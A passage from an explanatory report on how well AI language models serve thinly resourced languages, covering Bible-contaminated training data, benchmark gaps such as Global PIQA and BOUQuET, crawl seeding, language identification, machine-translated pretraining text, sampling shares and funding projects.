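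Communities may differ on whether to accept a model contaminated by religious text, so several teams leave the choice to speakers or limit who can use the results. Domingues and colleagues, who work with a Guarani community near São Paulo, say its members should decide whether to use the better but contaminated model. They would restrict it to people who understand the risks and advise against public release. They write that a filter for words such as "Jesus" would catch the obvious cases but certainly not all of them. Gonçalves and colleagues left out all religious text and got permission from the writers whose work they used. They didn't measure how much this reduced quality. Rowe and colleagues share their Kiriol data only with academic researchers who ask for it, partly for copyright reasons and partly to keep it out of large multilingual models that Kiriol speakers never agreed to.

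These limits cover only the data each team controls. Developers of a general model can still train on the Bible text in FineWeb2 without asking the communities concerned.

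## Do speakers of thinly covered languages get worse models, and can anyone tell?

Most of the models in the scripture experiments were small or several years old. The large general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 were trained on far more text. In most of the languages researchers have tested, they answer simple questions almost as well as in English, but in a few they do barely better than guessing. Most of the world's languages have no suitable test.

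### Everyday questions in 131 language varieties

The broadest recent comparison is *Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025), a test of everyday knowledge. More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries contributed to it. One part has 103 questions about objects, time, space and counting, machine-translated from English into 131 language varieties and checked by native speakers. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. For the other part, speakers of 136 varieties wrote their own questions, each with two possible answers. The final set has 100 of these per variety, and about 60% mention local foods, customs or other culturally specific things.

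The 2026 version of the paper tests seven closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and 139 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table shows the gap between the best and worst languages on the translated questions for four of the closed models, all since superseded.

| Model | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | English, 100% | Ekpeye, 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Serbian, 99% | Ekpeye, 33% |
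| GPT-5.4 | Peruvian Spanish, 99% | Ekpeye, 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Finnish, 99% | Ekpeye, 20% |

People speak Ekpeye in southern Nigeria. With about 100 questions, even a score of 33% could be luck.

Ekpeye is far from typical, though. The best model scored at least 90% in 125 of the 131 varieties. It got 98% in Swahili and Amharic and 97% in Moroccan Arabic, although all three have very little web text relative to their number of speakers. The four languages below 80% are all Nigerian: Ekpeye, Idoma (37%), Isoko (60%) and Urhobo (66%).

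The gap is wider for people who need a model they can run themselves. Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model in the study, averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages.

Models seem to do better in small languages that are related to a large one. Marwari, Dhundari and Shekhawati, spoken in the Indian state of Rajasthan, have almost no labelled data, yet the best model scored between 96% and 100% in them, probably because they resemble Hindi. On locally written questions in Burushaski, a language of northern Pakistan with no known relatives, the best model scored 59%, where guessing would score 50%.

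A model can also understand a language without knowing much about its speakers' lives. In Lingala, a major language of the two Congos, the best score fell from 92% on the translated questions to 72% on the local ones. In Plateau Malagasy, spoken in Madagascar, it fell from 95% to 76%. Part of each drop may be because the local questions were harder, since each team wrote its own.

These scores probably overstate the models' abilities. A multiple-choice question requires the model to read the language but not to write it. The test also covers only languages for which someone volunteered, which leaves out every Indigenous language of the Americas. However, the team limited how long the models could reason, and a higher limit might have raised some scores.

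The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, concludes that the gap between English and other languages is wider than global tests suggest. It reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of everyday reasoning when the questions were in dialect. On the two Slovenian dialects in *Global PIQA*, however, the best model scored 93% and 99%. The two tests used different questions and models, so newer models may handle dialect better, or one test may be harder.

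The survey's other example is an Arabic test on which a model from the region beat GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is weaker evidence of a language gap because it compares different models in Arabic rather than the same model in Arabic and English.

### Counting languages or counting people

In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2022) made the first global estimate of how unequally people benefit from language technology. They combined published results for each task with the number of speakers of each language to find where new work would help the most people. They argued that the amount of data is a poor guide to that inequality.

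A model's average score can depend heavily on whether the average counts people or languages equally. Suppose a model scores 98% in a language with 600 million speakers and 37% in one with a million. Its average is 97.9% if every speaker counts equally, but 67.5% if both languages do. A developer who reports only the first figure can make the model look nearly finished, even though the smaller community can't use it.

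The 2022 estimate covers an earlier generation of systems, which researchers mostly scored one task at a time. Today a single model translates, answers questions and does arithmetic in dozens of languages, so its makers' choice of training text affects all of those tasks.

Investment in language models is still uneven across languages. Occhini and colleagues compared the number of models for each language with its number of speakers, and linked part of the pattern to the European Union's support for minority languages. They argue that their results contradict industry pledges to leave no language behind.

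### How much does data explain?

Massoud and Ahmadi checked whether the resources in their ABAQUS index predict how well models perform. The table gives the rank correlations for four tasks.

| Task | Languages | Number of corpora | Parallel data | Grammars | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 807 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Finding a sentence's translation | 807 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
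| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 833 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Reading comprehension | 112 | 0.60 | 0.69 | −0.16 | 0.27 |

Squaring a correlation gives a rough idea of how much variation one factor explains in another. By that measure, the number of corpora explains about a quarter of the variation in languages' rank for translation, and parallel data explains about half of the variation in reading comprehension.

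The correlation for translation is weaker evidence than it looks. It is based on how many of nine corpora include a language, not on how much text they contain. One of the nine, MADLAD-400, was also used to train one of the three translation systems tested. When Massoud and Ahmadi left that corpus out, the correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.33.

The reading comprehension result comes from the 112 languages that have a reading test. Most of these have more training data than the thousands of languages without one, so the result may not hold for those.

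The number of models that list a language as supported is a poor guide to translation quality. Its correlation was 0.37, slightly below that for speaker numbers.

Russian ranks second in Common Crawl, but having that much web text doesn't guarantee results close to English. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) tested open-weight models on school mathematics problems human-translated from English into ten other languages. Each model was first given six worked examples. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

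| Model | English | Russian | Japanese | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 86.0 | 75.6 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.6 | 86.4 | 77.6 | 83.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87.2 | 72.8 | 76.0 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8 | 62.4 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.8 |

The two strongest models score nine or ten points lower in Russian than in English, and the gap is larger for the other models. Gemma 3 does almost as well in Swahili as in Russian, although FineWeb2 has about a thousand times as many words of Russian. Gemma 3 does worst in Japanese, one of the largest languages on the web.

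Takase and Honda suggest that developers don't train on the web's mix of languages. Since most companies don't publish their mix, the researchers estimated it from the models' output. They had each model write 100,000 texts from an empty prompt, so that nothing steered it towards a language, and used software to identify the language of each text. The table compares the results with a sample of Common Crawl.

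| Source | English | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 9.8% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | 1.3% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4% | 0.6% | 22.8% | 0.4% |

If these estimates are right, Russian's share of the training text is between a seventh and a twenty-fifth of its share of the web. The researchers checked the method against the published mix for Llama 2, and the rankings of languages agreed well, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. But that check covers only the order of languages, not the exact percentages. The estimates also come from small versions of each model, and none covers the largest commercial systems.

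Even the estimated mix of training data doesn't explain the differences among the other languages. Russian and Japanese have similar estimated shares of Gemma 3's training data, but the percentage of problems the model solves is ten points higher in Russian.

Much of the Russian gap comes from writing out the reasoning in Russian rather than from reading the question. In the first experiment, the models worked through each problem in the language of the question. When Takase and Honda had them read the question in Russian but reason in English, Gemma 3 rose to 91.2% and Qwen3 to 90.0%, closing about half the gap with their English scores. The same change did not improve Gemma 3's score in Swahili.

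Knowledge of a culture depends more directly on text in its language than general skills do. Sarashina2.2, a small model trained on a lot of Japanese, got 52.0% on one set of questions about Japan, while Qwen2.5 32B, more than ten times its size, got 26.8%. On a hard English test of professional knowledge, Sarashina2.2 got 36.1% and Qwen2.5 got 68.7%. Across all the models in the study, general skills rose with the total amount of training, while scores on Japanese culture rose with the amount of training in Japanese. Both trends are loose, and the study covered no other culture. Qwen2.5 also scored slightly higher than Sarashina2.2 on one of the three Japanese culture tests.

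This suggests that as general models improve, their scores on mathematics translated into a language such as Lingala will rise well before the models learn much about daily life in Kinshasa.

### Understanding a language and writing it

Alastruey and colleagues measured reading and writing separately, for about 1,560 languages, using Bible text. Their test set is the Gospel of John.

The team measured understanding by having the systems translate the verses into English. It scored the results with MetricX, a neural network that compares a translation with a human one. It then used translations into English that people had already rated to convert those scores to the 1-to-5 scale that its human raters use. An average of 2.5 means roughly that a system conveys the core meaning of most sentences, and the team calls 3.5 good. The table shows how many languages reached each level.

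| System | Languages at 2.5 or above | Languages at 3.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (2022) | 221 | about 130 |
| OMT-NLLB (2026) | 416 | about 130 |
| OMT-LLaMA 8B (2026) | 440 | about 130 |

The paper's summary says that the new systems double the number of languages that models "understand sufficiently well", from about 200 to over 400. This is true by the lower bar, but the number of languages that a system understands well by the higher bar has hardly changed since 2022.

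To measure writing, the team had the systems translate English Bible verses into each language and compared the output with the published translation. Quality fell to near random after 300 to 400 languages for the other systems and after about 1,200 for the new ones. So the 1,200 figure counts languages in which the output matches the published translation better than chance, but it doesn't show that a speaker could use the output.

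The team acknowledges that none of its automatic scores can measure grammar or natural phrasing in rare languages, so it doesn't know how many languages have good enough translations. It also didn't try hard to find the best instructions for the competing systems, and some of those systems might handle more languages with better instructions.

People rated a much smaller sample, covering 57 language directions. The table compares OMT-LLaMA with the strongest competing system. Here "better-resourced" means at least a million parallel sentences.

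| Direction | OMT-LLaMA | Competing system |
|---|---|---|
| Between better-resourced languages | 4.03 | 3.45 |
| Low-resource into better-resourced | 3.26 | 2.69 |
| Better-resourced into low-resource | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| Between low-resource languages | 2.96 | 2.66 |

These ratings are the best evidence that the new systems write small languages better than older systems did. The gain is largest in translation into low-resource languages, where the competitor was weakest. But a rating of 3 is well short of 4, which the team describes as really good. For Hausa into Central Kanuri, Spanish into Tzotzil and Purepecha into Spanish, most translations from both systems got the lowest possible mark.

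### Why the Bible is the exam

For most languages, the Bible is the only text available for testing a model. In the ABAQUS index, 210 of 8,168 languages appear in any of nine standard benchmarks, mostly because of FLORES-200, a translation test that covers about 200. Tests of harder skills cover far fewer languages. Massoud and Ahmadi list a test of mathematics and coding by AI agents that covers 12 languages and a test for made-up facts that covers six. One model is claimed to cover about 2,370 languages, but the benchmarks can't be used to check that claim for roughly nine in ten of them.

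The index doesn't count every test. Alastruey and colleagues evaluated 1,714 language varieties on the Bible and two datasets of ordinary text. Even if those two datasets had no languages in common, the Bible would be the only test for more than 1,200 varieties. Massoud and Ahmadi also used Bible text for the three broadest tasks in the correlation table above.

Testing on scripture has several flaws:

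- **The exam matches the training text.** For most small languages, a model has learned mainly from the Bible. Scoring it on more Bible text rewards exactly the kind of writing it has seen and can't detect the collapse on everyday text that researchers found for Kiriol and Yoruba.
- **The model may have seen the answers.** Alastruey and colleagues reserved John for testing but say that models have probably read the entire Bible anyway. Massoud and Ahmadi describe their verses as held out, yet they didn't train the systems they tested. One of those is Apertus, which learned from FineWeb2 and its many Bible pages.
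- **The books repeat each other.** About 30% of the verses in John closely match the meaning of verses elsewhere in the Bible. The team chose John because it differs most from the other Gospels, so a test on Matthew, Mark or Luke would probably overlap even more.

When translating into English, a model that recognises the names Jesus and Nicodemus in an unfamiliar language could recite the right English passage from memory without understanding the rest. The scores don't distinguish this from real translation, so the count of 440 languages may be too high.

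The check for wrong-language output may add to the bias. Models often translate into a related language instead of the one requested, so the team lowers the scores of such translations. In at least some tests, it detects them with GlotLID, a language identifier trained only on the Bible for most of its languages. A translation in everyday words could therefore lose marks because GlotLID doesn't recognise the language.

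### A test written for the purpose

Meta created *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025) to avoid these problems. Linguists wrote new paragraphs by hand in French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish, then translated them into English themselves. The team later added Egyptian Arabic. The first version had 1,750 sentences from eight domains, including dialogue, fiction, social media comments, instructions and opinion. Each paragraph has notes on its context for translators.

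The text is new, so no model could have read it before its release. The team also planned to keep 522 of the sentences hidden at first. Anyone can now download the published part, so later models may train on it.

BOUQuET's translators can work from English or any of the source languages. By March 2026 BOUQuET covered 275 languages from 56 families. Volunteers had translated into 18 of these, and commercial translators into the rest.

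The table shows average chrF++ scores on BOUQuET, with languages grouped by Alastruey and colleagues' estimate of how much parallel data each has. GPT-OSS 120B is a general-purpose open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Parallel data | Languages | OMT-LLaMA 8B, into English | OMT-LLaMA 8B, from English | GPT-OSS 120B, into English | GPT-OSS 120B, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23 | 65.1 | 60.7 | 64.6 | 63.6 |
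| Medium | 72 | 53.5 | 45.8 | 49.9 | 43.7 |
| Low | 79 | 38.7 | 30.8 | 33.6 | 26.0 |
| Very low | 48 | 27.6 | 18.8 | 25.4 | 16.0 |
| Zero | 53 | 21.6 | 12.6 | 24.3 | 13.4 |

Translation quality falls steadily as the amount of parallel data shrinks. The pattern is clearer than the ABAQUS correlations, partly because the groups reflect how much data exists and not just whether any does. In the last row, all 16 systems scored between 20 and 25 when translating into English. Dedicated translation systems have no advantage there over general ones, which suggests that none of the systems understands much of these languages.

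The Bible results can't be compared directly with the BOUQuET results, because the Bible figures are mostly counts of languages above a threshold, the BOUQuET figures are averages, and the two tests cover different sets of languages. Still, 1,289 of the 1,561 varieties in the Bible test belong to the "very low" group. In that group on BOUQuET, OMT-LLaMA's score for translation from English is only about six points above its score in languages with no parallel data. If that holds for the rest of the group, many of the 1,200 languages that the systems can supposedly write score only slightly higher on everyday text than languages with no parallel data.

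BOUQuET has its own weaknesses. Andrews and colleagues found it easier to translate than an earlier Meta test made of chat, news and health text. The rankings of systems and languages also differed between the two tests, so a developer's choice of test can change which languages seem well served. Where a language has few professional translators, nobody at Meta may be able to check whether the reference translation is good, so a model could lose marks for a correct translation.

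### What it costs users

*Global PIQA* used Gemini models to translate its English questions and asked native speakers to correct the results. Corrections changed an average of 25 characters per question, but 274 in Ekpeye, 209 in Idoma and 132 in Urhobo. These are three of the four languages in which the best model scored lowest, so speakers of some of the worst-served languages had to do the most correction work.

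Some contributors tried using models to write questions. A Tamil group called the output "consistently inadequate" and wrote its own. Two other groups reported keeping 15% and 22% of the models' drafts. Models might produce many weak questions in English too, but the Tamil case shows how little a multiple-choice score can reveal, because the best model got 99% on the translated Tamil questions.

Press reports document more serious harm, but they concern older translation systems, and neither case below shows that a lack of training data caused the error.

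In August 2018 Reuters reported that a Burmese post on Facebook had called for the killing of all "kalars", a slur for Rohingya and other Muslims. Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." An English speaker relying on the translation would have seen no reason to report the post. Facebook switched off Burmese translation soon afterwards.

In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported on a Pashto-speaking refugee from Afghanistan whose asylum claim a US court had denied. Her written application seemed to contradict her interviews, in which she said she had gone through one event alone. A volunteer translator found that the software used for the application had changed "I" to "we".

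## What has been shown to widen coverage?

A seed set contains a few thousand translated sentences in a language, far too few for pretraining. To get more text, researchers have looked for websites that crawlers had not visited, searched archives for pages with the wrong language label and translated English text by machine. Developers can also repeat text in small languages more often during training. The evidence for these methods is uneven, and most of it comes from languages that already have a fair amount of text.

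### Feeding the crawl

Common Crawl's software starts from a list of web addresses, called seeds, and follows the links it finds. It can miss a website that no visited page links to, such as a village school's. In late 2024 Common Crawl began asking speakers of languages other than English to submit addresses of websites they know. By September 2025 it had added more than 4,700 addresses from 67 people, according to its *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025).

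Data Science for Social Impact, the Pretoria lab behind AfirkaLLM, ran a similar campaign for African languages. Eighty-five contributors in 19 countries listed 700 web addresses in 34 languages. The next crawl contained 343,000 more African-language pages than the previous one. Pages in Setswana increased by 279%, in Sango by 259% and in Luganda by 160%.

The lab attributes this growth to the campaign, but its evidence is a comparison of one crawl with the next. A post by a University of Pretoria research associate, *African languages just hit their highest-ever representation on the web* (2026), is more cautious, saying only "we believe" that such projects contributed. It gives the same figure of 343,000 pages but dates it to the January 2026 crawl rather than late 2025. It also reports that African languages' share of the crawl, 0.057%, was 18.5% above its previous peak.

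*November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025) reports that the November crawl held 2.29 billion pages. If the January crawl was about the same size, it had about 1.3 million African-language pages, up from about 960,000. The earlier peak would correspond to about 1.1 million, so around 140,000 of the new pages only made up for a dip, and around 200,000 took the total to a new high. Swahili, which already had more text than most African languages, grew by 45% to 294,000 pages and supplied more than a quarter of the gain.

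Ordinary variation between crawls could produce part of this growth. The November crawl included 636 million addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before, nearly 2,000 times the African gain. But Setswana and Sango nearly quadrupled in one step, which seems more likely to come from a few newly found websites than from chance. The lab doesn't report how many of the new pages are on the 700 listed websites or on websites they link to, so the campaign could account for most of the growth or only a small part.

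The lab also reports that the crawl collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains, a 38-fold expansion in African domains. This page count is over 20 times the number of African-language pages in the whole crawl, so most of the pages must be in English, French or other non-African languages, or in African languages that Common Crawl has no label for.

Common Crawl has not yet measured how its own seeds, the websites where its crawl starts, affect its coverage of Arabic. *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) describes a list of 30,000 websites donated by the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Ten native speakers had rated the websites over about four months, reading 20 articles from each. Common Crawl removed the websites that the speakers or a language model had rated badly, those it seemed unable to reach, and those no longer in Arabic, which left 18,200. It expects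 the amount of Arabic in its archive to grow "over time".

All the donated websites came from earlier Common Crawl archives, but only 46% of those that passed the quality checks had appeared in the three most recent crawls. Seeding can therefore bring back websites that the crawler has stopped visiting, as well as find new ones.

Sefat, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) built *GlotWeb*, an index of more than 169,000 links in over 400 languages. They started from search engine results and Common Crawl data, followed links within each website to find more pages in the same language, and checked every page with a language identifier and a word list. They also removed most religious pages, so the index addresses the narrow range of text as well as the amount. About 47% of its languages are missing from three well-known multilingual datasets, but FineWeb2 isn't one of the three and may include many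 of the missing languages.

An average of about 400 links per language is roughly the number of documents FineWeb2 has for a typical language. But a model would learn things from 400 pages of news, stories and local notices that it can't learn from the 260 chapters of the New Testament. Speakers would still need to read samples, since FineWeb2's word-list filter cleaned up the Bavarian corpus but left the Gilaki corpus mostly in other languages.

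Seeding can't find text that nobody has put online, and there may be less text online than campaigners hope. OBDILCI (2026), an observatory that measures languages on the internet, examined the million most visited websites and the websites under 29 address endings. Most of these endings belong to countries in the French-speaking world or to countries where local languages have many speakers. It found local and minority languages to be far scarcer than even the most pessimistic forecast had predicted.

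### Recovering mislabelled pages

Data Science for Social Impact argues that much of Africa's missing text is already in the archive but labelled as the wrong language. A developer who selects pages labelled Hausa, for example, will miss a Hausa page labelled Arabic. The remedy is to run a better language identifier over the pages already collected.

The lab's pipeline, AfriCC, started from a shortlist of 892,000 pages in the enlarged crawl. It kept a page only if two programs, GlotLID and AfroLID, agreed on its language. AfroLID was built specifically for African languages. This left 109,062 pages, or 12% of the shortlist.

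Requiring both programs to agree makes the result cleaner but smaller. Suppose each program recognises 80% of the genuine pages in a language and wrongly accepts 1% of the others. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept 64% of the genuine pages and only 0.01% of the others. In practice their mistakes overlap, because programs trained on similar text tend to misclassify the same pages. AfroLID scored only 43.5 out of 100 on the web lines that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues collected, even for languages it covers, so the 783,000 pages that the pipeline discarded probably included many genuine ones.

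These numbers describe a filter and don't show how much hidden text the lab recovered. Measuring that would require counting the pages that Common Crawl had labelled as some other language and that speakers confirmed were in African languages. The 109,062 pages make up about 1% of the 10.2 million documents in the lab's merged collection. Nearly all the rest must have come from elsewhere, chiefly existing corpora.

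The result also casts some doubt on the seeding figures. By Common Crawl's labels, the crawl had roughly 1.3 million African-language pages, twelve times as many as AfriCC confirmed. The shortlist may have left out many of these pages, and the agreement rule certainly removed some. But the 343,000 new pages were also counted by label, and nobody has reported reading a sample of them.

Speed has been another obstacle, because a corpus builder has to classify billions of pages to find a few thousand in the target language. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Languages in Common Crawl Data is a Needles-in-a-Haystack Problem*, minimized the computing used on clearly irrelevant pages. Their pipeline filters one snapshot of the archive in two hours, and they used it to build web corpora for several French-based creoles. At that speed, filtering the 96 snapshots behind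 FineWeb2 would take about eight days. A small team can therefore practically search the whole archive for a single language, provided the team has an identifier that recognizes that language.

### Translating English by machine

Machine translation can produce far more text than searching for existing text can. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) used open systems to translate a random sample of 155 million English web documents, about 100 billion tokens, into 36 languages, which gave 4.8 trillion tokens. The sample came from a collection that a quality classifier had already filtered. Every language gets much the same documents, so Maltese ends up with about as much text as Swedish. The Maltese and Irish portions are 182 and 153 times the size of the text in those languages in HPLT 3.0.

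Researchers trained models of about two billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of translated text each and compared them with models trained on web text from HPLT 2. On standard tests in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translated text matched the final HPLT score after about 28 billion tokens and finished about 15% higher.

Idahl and colleagues point out that the better English source could explain the whole gain. The English documents had passed a stricter quality filter than the HPLT documents, so the two corpora differed in filtering as well as in translation. The tests may also favour translated text, because many of them are translations from English. When the team compared the wording and subjects of the test questions with both corpora, most tests had more close matches in the translated one.

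In blind comparisons of text written by the two kinds of model, human readers preferred the model trained on original web text more often in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the other model more often only in Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian. A language model acting as judge had not found the other model worse. The number of human judgments ranged from 20 for Spanish to 243 for Swedish, so the results for single languages are weak.

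Norwegian also gave the clearest test of local knowledge. Models trained on original Norwegian text did better throughout training at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. Models trained on translations did better, late in training, on Norwegian versions of two American tests of common sense and elementary science. This is to be expected, because an English web page about school science keeps its facts fairly well when translated, but even a large amount of translated English contains few Norwegian proverbs and little about Norwegian television.

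Translated text has a recognisable style, which researchers call translationese. It uses a smaller range of words and fewer idioms, and it borrows sentence patterns from the source language. Systems that translate one sentence at a time can add other faults, such as switching between polite and familiar forms of "you" within a paragraph. Idahl and colleagues warn that their corpus also inherits a bias towards factual, formal prose over speech and dialect. It therefore adds a great deal of text, but mostly of a kind the web corpora already have.

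For *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated about 100 billion tokens of educational English web pages into nine languages, including Swahili and Welsh, with a small version of Meta's NLLB system. They then trained TransWebLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 1.5 trillion tokens of the translations and the English originals. It scored 44.4% on a set of Swahili tests, compared with 40.2% for Google's Gemma, a model twice its size. In Welsh it scored 38.7%, compared with 37.1% for a larger model built for that language.

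The team then continued training with 90 billion more tokens, about half of them from ordinary web pages in the ten languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on tests that French and Indonesian speakers wrote for their own languages. The last column shows the best result among models that other teams had trained for those languages or regions.

| Test | Translated text only | With real web text added | Best specialised model |
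|---|---|---|---|
| French grammar | 67.2 | 73.1 | 79.8 |
| French vocabulary | 63.0 | 76.5 | 79.0 |
| Indonesian cultural reasoning, standard language | 49.6 | 59.8 | 66.4 |
| Indonesian cultural reasoning, Jakarta speech | 48.1 | 55.5 | 58.9 |

The Indonesian questions offer two answers each, so the model trained only on translations did no better than chance, even after training on about 150 billion tokens of Indonesian. The French percentages are consistent with a test of 119 questions, so the grammar gain would be about seven questions and the vocabulary gain about sixteen. On the broader reasoning tests, which are mostly translations, the added web text raised the average by less than one point and left the Swahili score unchanged.

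These effects are large given that real web text made up less than 3% of all the training text. However, the study did not continue training a model on translations alone for comparison, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training. Wang and colleagues also repeated the available Indonesian, Swahili and Welsh web text to reach the intended amount. Even so, the gains on idiom-rich and local material agree with the Norwegian results, which came from a different team and a different English source.

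None of this is possible for a language without a working translation system. Wang and colleagues used a system that supports 200 languages, and Idahl and colleagues had to combine three families of systems to reach 36. If a language's only parallel data is a New Testament, the translation system would probably produce fluent lines about crowds and spirits, as the Guarani Mbya model did, and a developer would generate billions of words of them. Idahl and colleagues didn't test the languages that gained the most text. They trained no model to check the Maltese or Irish text, and native speakers rated the translation systems in only seven languages, on ten documents each.

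Another risk of releasing such text is that future crawls may collect it, and developers may then train new translation systems on the output of older ones. Idahl and colleagues mark their corpus as synthetic for this reason, but a label in a dataset's description is lost when someone copies a paragraph onto a website.

### Changing each language's share

A developer can also change how often the model sees each language without adding any text. If a corpus has $n_i$ tokens in language $i$, tempered sampling gives that language the share

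$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{\tau}}{\sum_j n_j^{\tau}}.$$

The developer picks $\tau$ between 0 and 1. At 1, each language keeps its natural share, and at 0, every language gets the same share.

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 million tokens in a large language, 100 million in a medium one and one million in a small one. At $\tau = 0.5$ the formula takes square roots, which turns the three amounts into 100, 10 and 1, so the large language gets 100/111, or 90.1%. The table assumes that the model trains on 10,101 million tokens, the size of the corpus. Brackets show how many times the model reads each language's text.

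| Method | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares ($\tau = 1$) | 99.0% (1) | 1.0% (1) | 0.01% (1) |
| Tempered ($\tau = 0.5$) | 90.1% (0.9) | 9.0% (9) | 0.9% (91) |
| Equal shares ($\tau = 0$) | 33.3% (0.3) | 33.3% (34) | 33.3% (3,367) |
| As equal as possible, at most four readings | 96.0% (0.97) | 4.0% (4) | 0.04% (4) |

Tempering raises the small language's share from one token in 10,000 to nearly one in 100, but only by repeating the same million tokens 91 times. If those tokens come from a Bible and a few web pages, the model will nearly memorise them.

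The last row follows a method called UniMax, which spreads training as evenly across languages as a limit on repetition allows. The *Lugha-Llama* project (2025) used it to prepare six billion tokens of text for adapting Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to African languages. The project drew on 19 languages and repeated text in the rarest at most four times, because earlier research had found no noticeable harm up to that point, according to Princeton's post *Lugha-Llama*. With that limit, the medium language's share in the example quadruples, while the small language still gets almost nothing.

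AfirkaLLM plans to use tempering to offset the dominance of Afrikaans and Swahili in its pool. In the wider pool, Afrikaans has about 5,600 times as much text as a language with a million tokens. At $\tau = 0.5$ the model would train on Afrikaans only about 75 times as often, but it would also repeat the smaller language's text about 75 times as often as the Afrikaans text. The lab's first post on the project presents tempering as one of the settings in its experiment on 40 languages but leaves the scores to a later post, so it is not evidence that tempering helps.

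The most systematic work on shares comes from ByteDance. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Polyglot Harmony*, wanted to predict the best mix without training a model on every possible one. They first measured how much one language gains from the others. Say a model trains on 100 billion tokens, 10 billion of them Arabic, and predicts Arabic text as well as an Arabic-only model trained on 21 billion. Arabic's actual share is 10%, but its effective share is 21%. More than 300 training runs, on mixes of two, three or five languages, led the team to this formula for the effective share:

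$$\tilde{r}_i = r_i + \Big(\sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{j \to i}\, r_j\Big)\left(1 - e^{-\eta_i r_i}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is language $i$'s actual share, $\alpha_{j \to i}$ is how strongly language $j$ helps language $i$, and $\eta_i$ sets how quickly that help reaches full strength as language $i$'s own share grows. If every $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\eta$ is 10, a language with a 10% share has an effective share of 21%, while one with a 50% share has an effective share of only 60%. The smaller language depends much more on help from other languages.

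Text in related languages also helps less as the total amount of training text grows, so the best share for each language changes with scale. With a few billion tokens, a language can benefit enough from its relatives that the developer can use more of the total for other languages. With trillions, it needs more text of its own. A mix that works best in a small trial can therefore be the wrong one for the full model. Guo and colleagues computed shares with their formula, trained models of 1.2 and 7 billion parameters on them, and report better results than with other ways of dividing the text.

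The method needs more text than most languages have. It takes six training runs per language, or 96 for 16 languages, and two of the six train only on text in that language. The smallest runs in the study used five billion tokens, while all of FineWeb2 contains about 570 million words of Swahili. The formula also gives a language with no text an effective share of zero, even if it has many related languages with plenty of text.

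The developer still has to decide how much each language's results matter, and experiments can't determine the right answer. The calculation minimises a weighted sum of prediction errors, and Guo and colleagues leave the weights to the user. Weighting languages by number of speakers would favour Bengali, while weighting them equally would favour Icelandic.

### Paying for new text

Where the web has too little text, someone has to pay people to produce or release it. In February 2025 the Gates Foundation and other donors pledged $10 million to make AI models more inclusive of African languages (Cheney, 2025, *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*). Microsoft has since announced the projects chosen in a funding call run with the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Masakhane, including a World Health Organization project on health information in ten languages, among them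 Hausa, Wolof and Chichewa.

Chichewa, which more than 20 million people speak in Malawi and neighbouring countries, is also the subject of a World Bank pilot with Gates funding. The project works with publishers, media houses and the national statistics office to build a digital library of the language, according to *Join Us for an Innovative Discussion on AI and Language Access* (2025), a workshop notice from the Malawian university MUBAS. By June 2026 it had collected about 7,000 hours of radio programmes, according to The Nation's *World Bank picks Malawi for first local language AI project*.

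The 7,000 hours of audio are over 60 times what the Bangladesh project recorded for 42 language varieties. At normal speaking speed, they would contain perhaps 40 to 60 million words, less any music or silence. Radio also has interviews, advertisements and callers, the kinds of language that web corpora lack. But a language model can't learn from the recordings until someone transcribes them, and automatic transcription needs a good Chichewa speech system, which is part of what the project wants to build. Neither the World Bank nor its partners have reported a model trained on the data.

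The largest promise so far comes from a coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, which the Gates Foundation announced in September 2026. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* sets the goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. The partners are still working out how to govern the coalition, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). Google is separately funding a project to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India.

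A goal counted in people favors work on languages with many speakers. The coalition could come close to 3.4 billion people by covering a few hundred languages, without reaching the thousands that have only a Bible or no text at all. Starting with the larger languages is defensible because many of them are badly served too, but success would be little evidence that the smallest languages are better served.

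### Consent, licences and control

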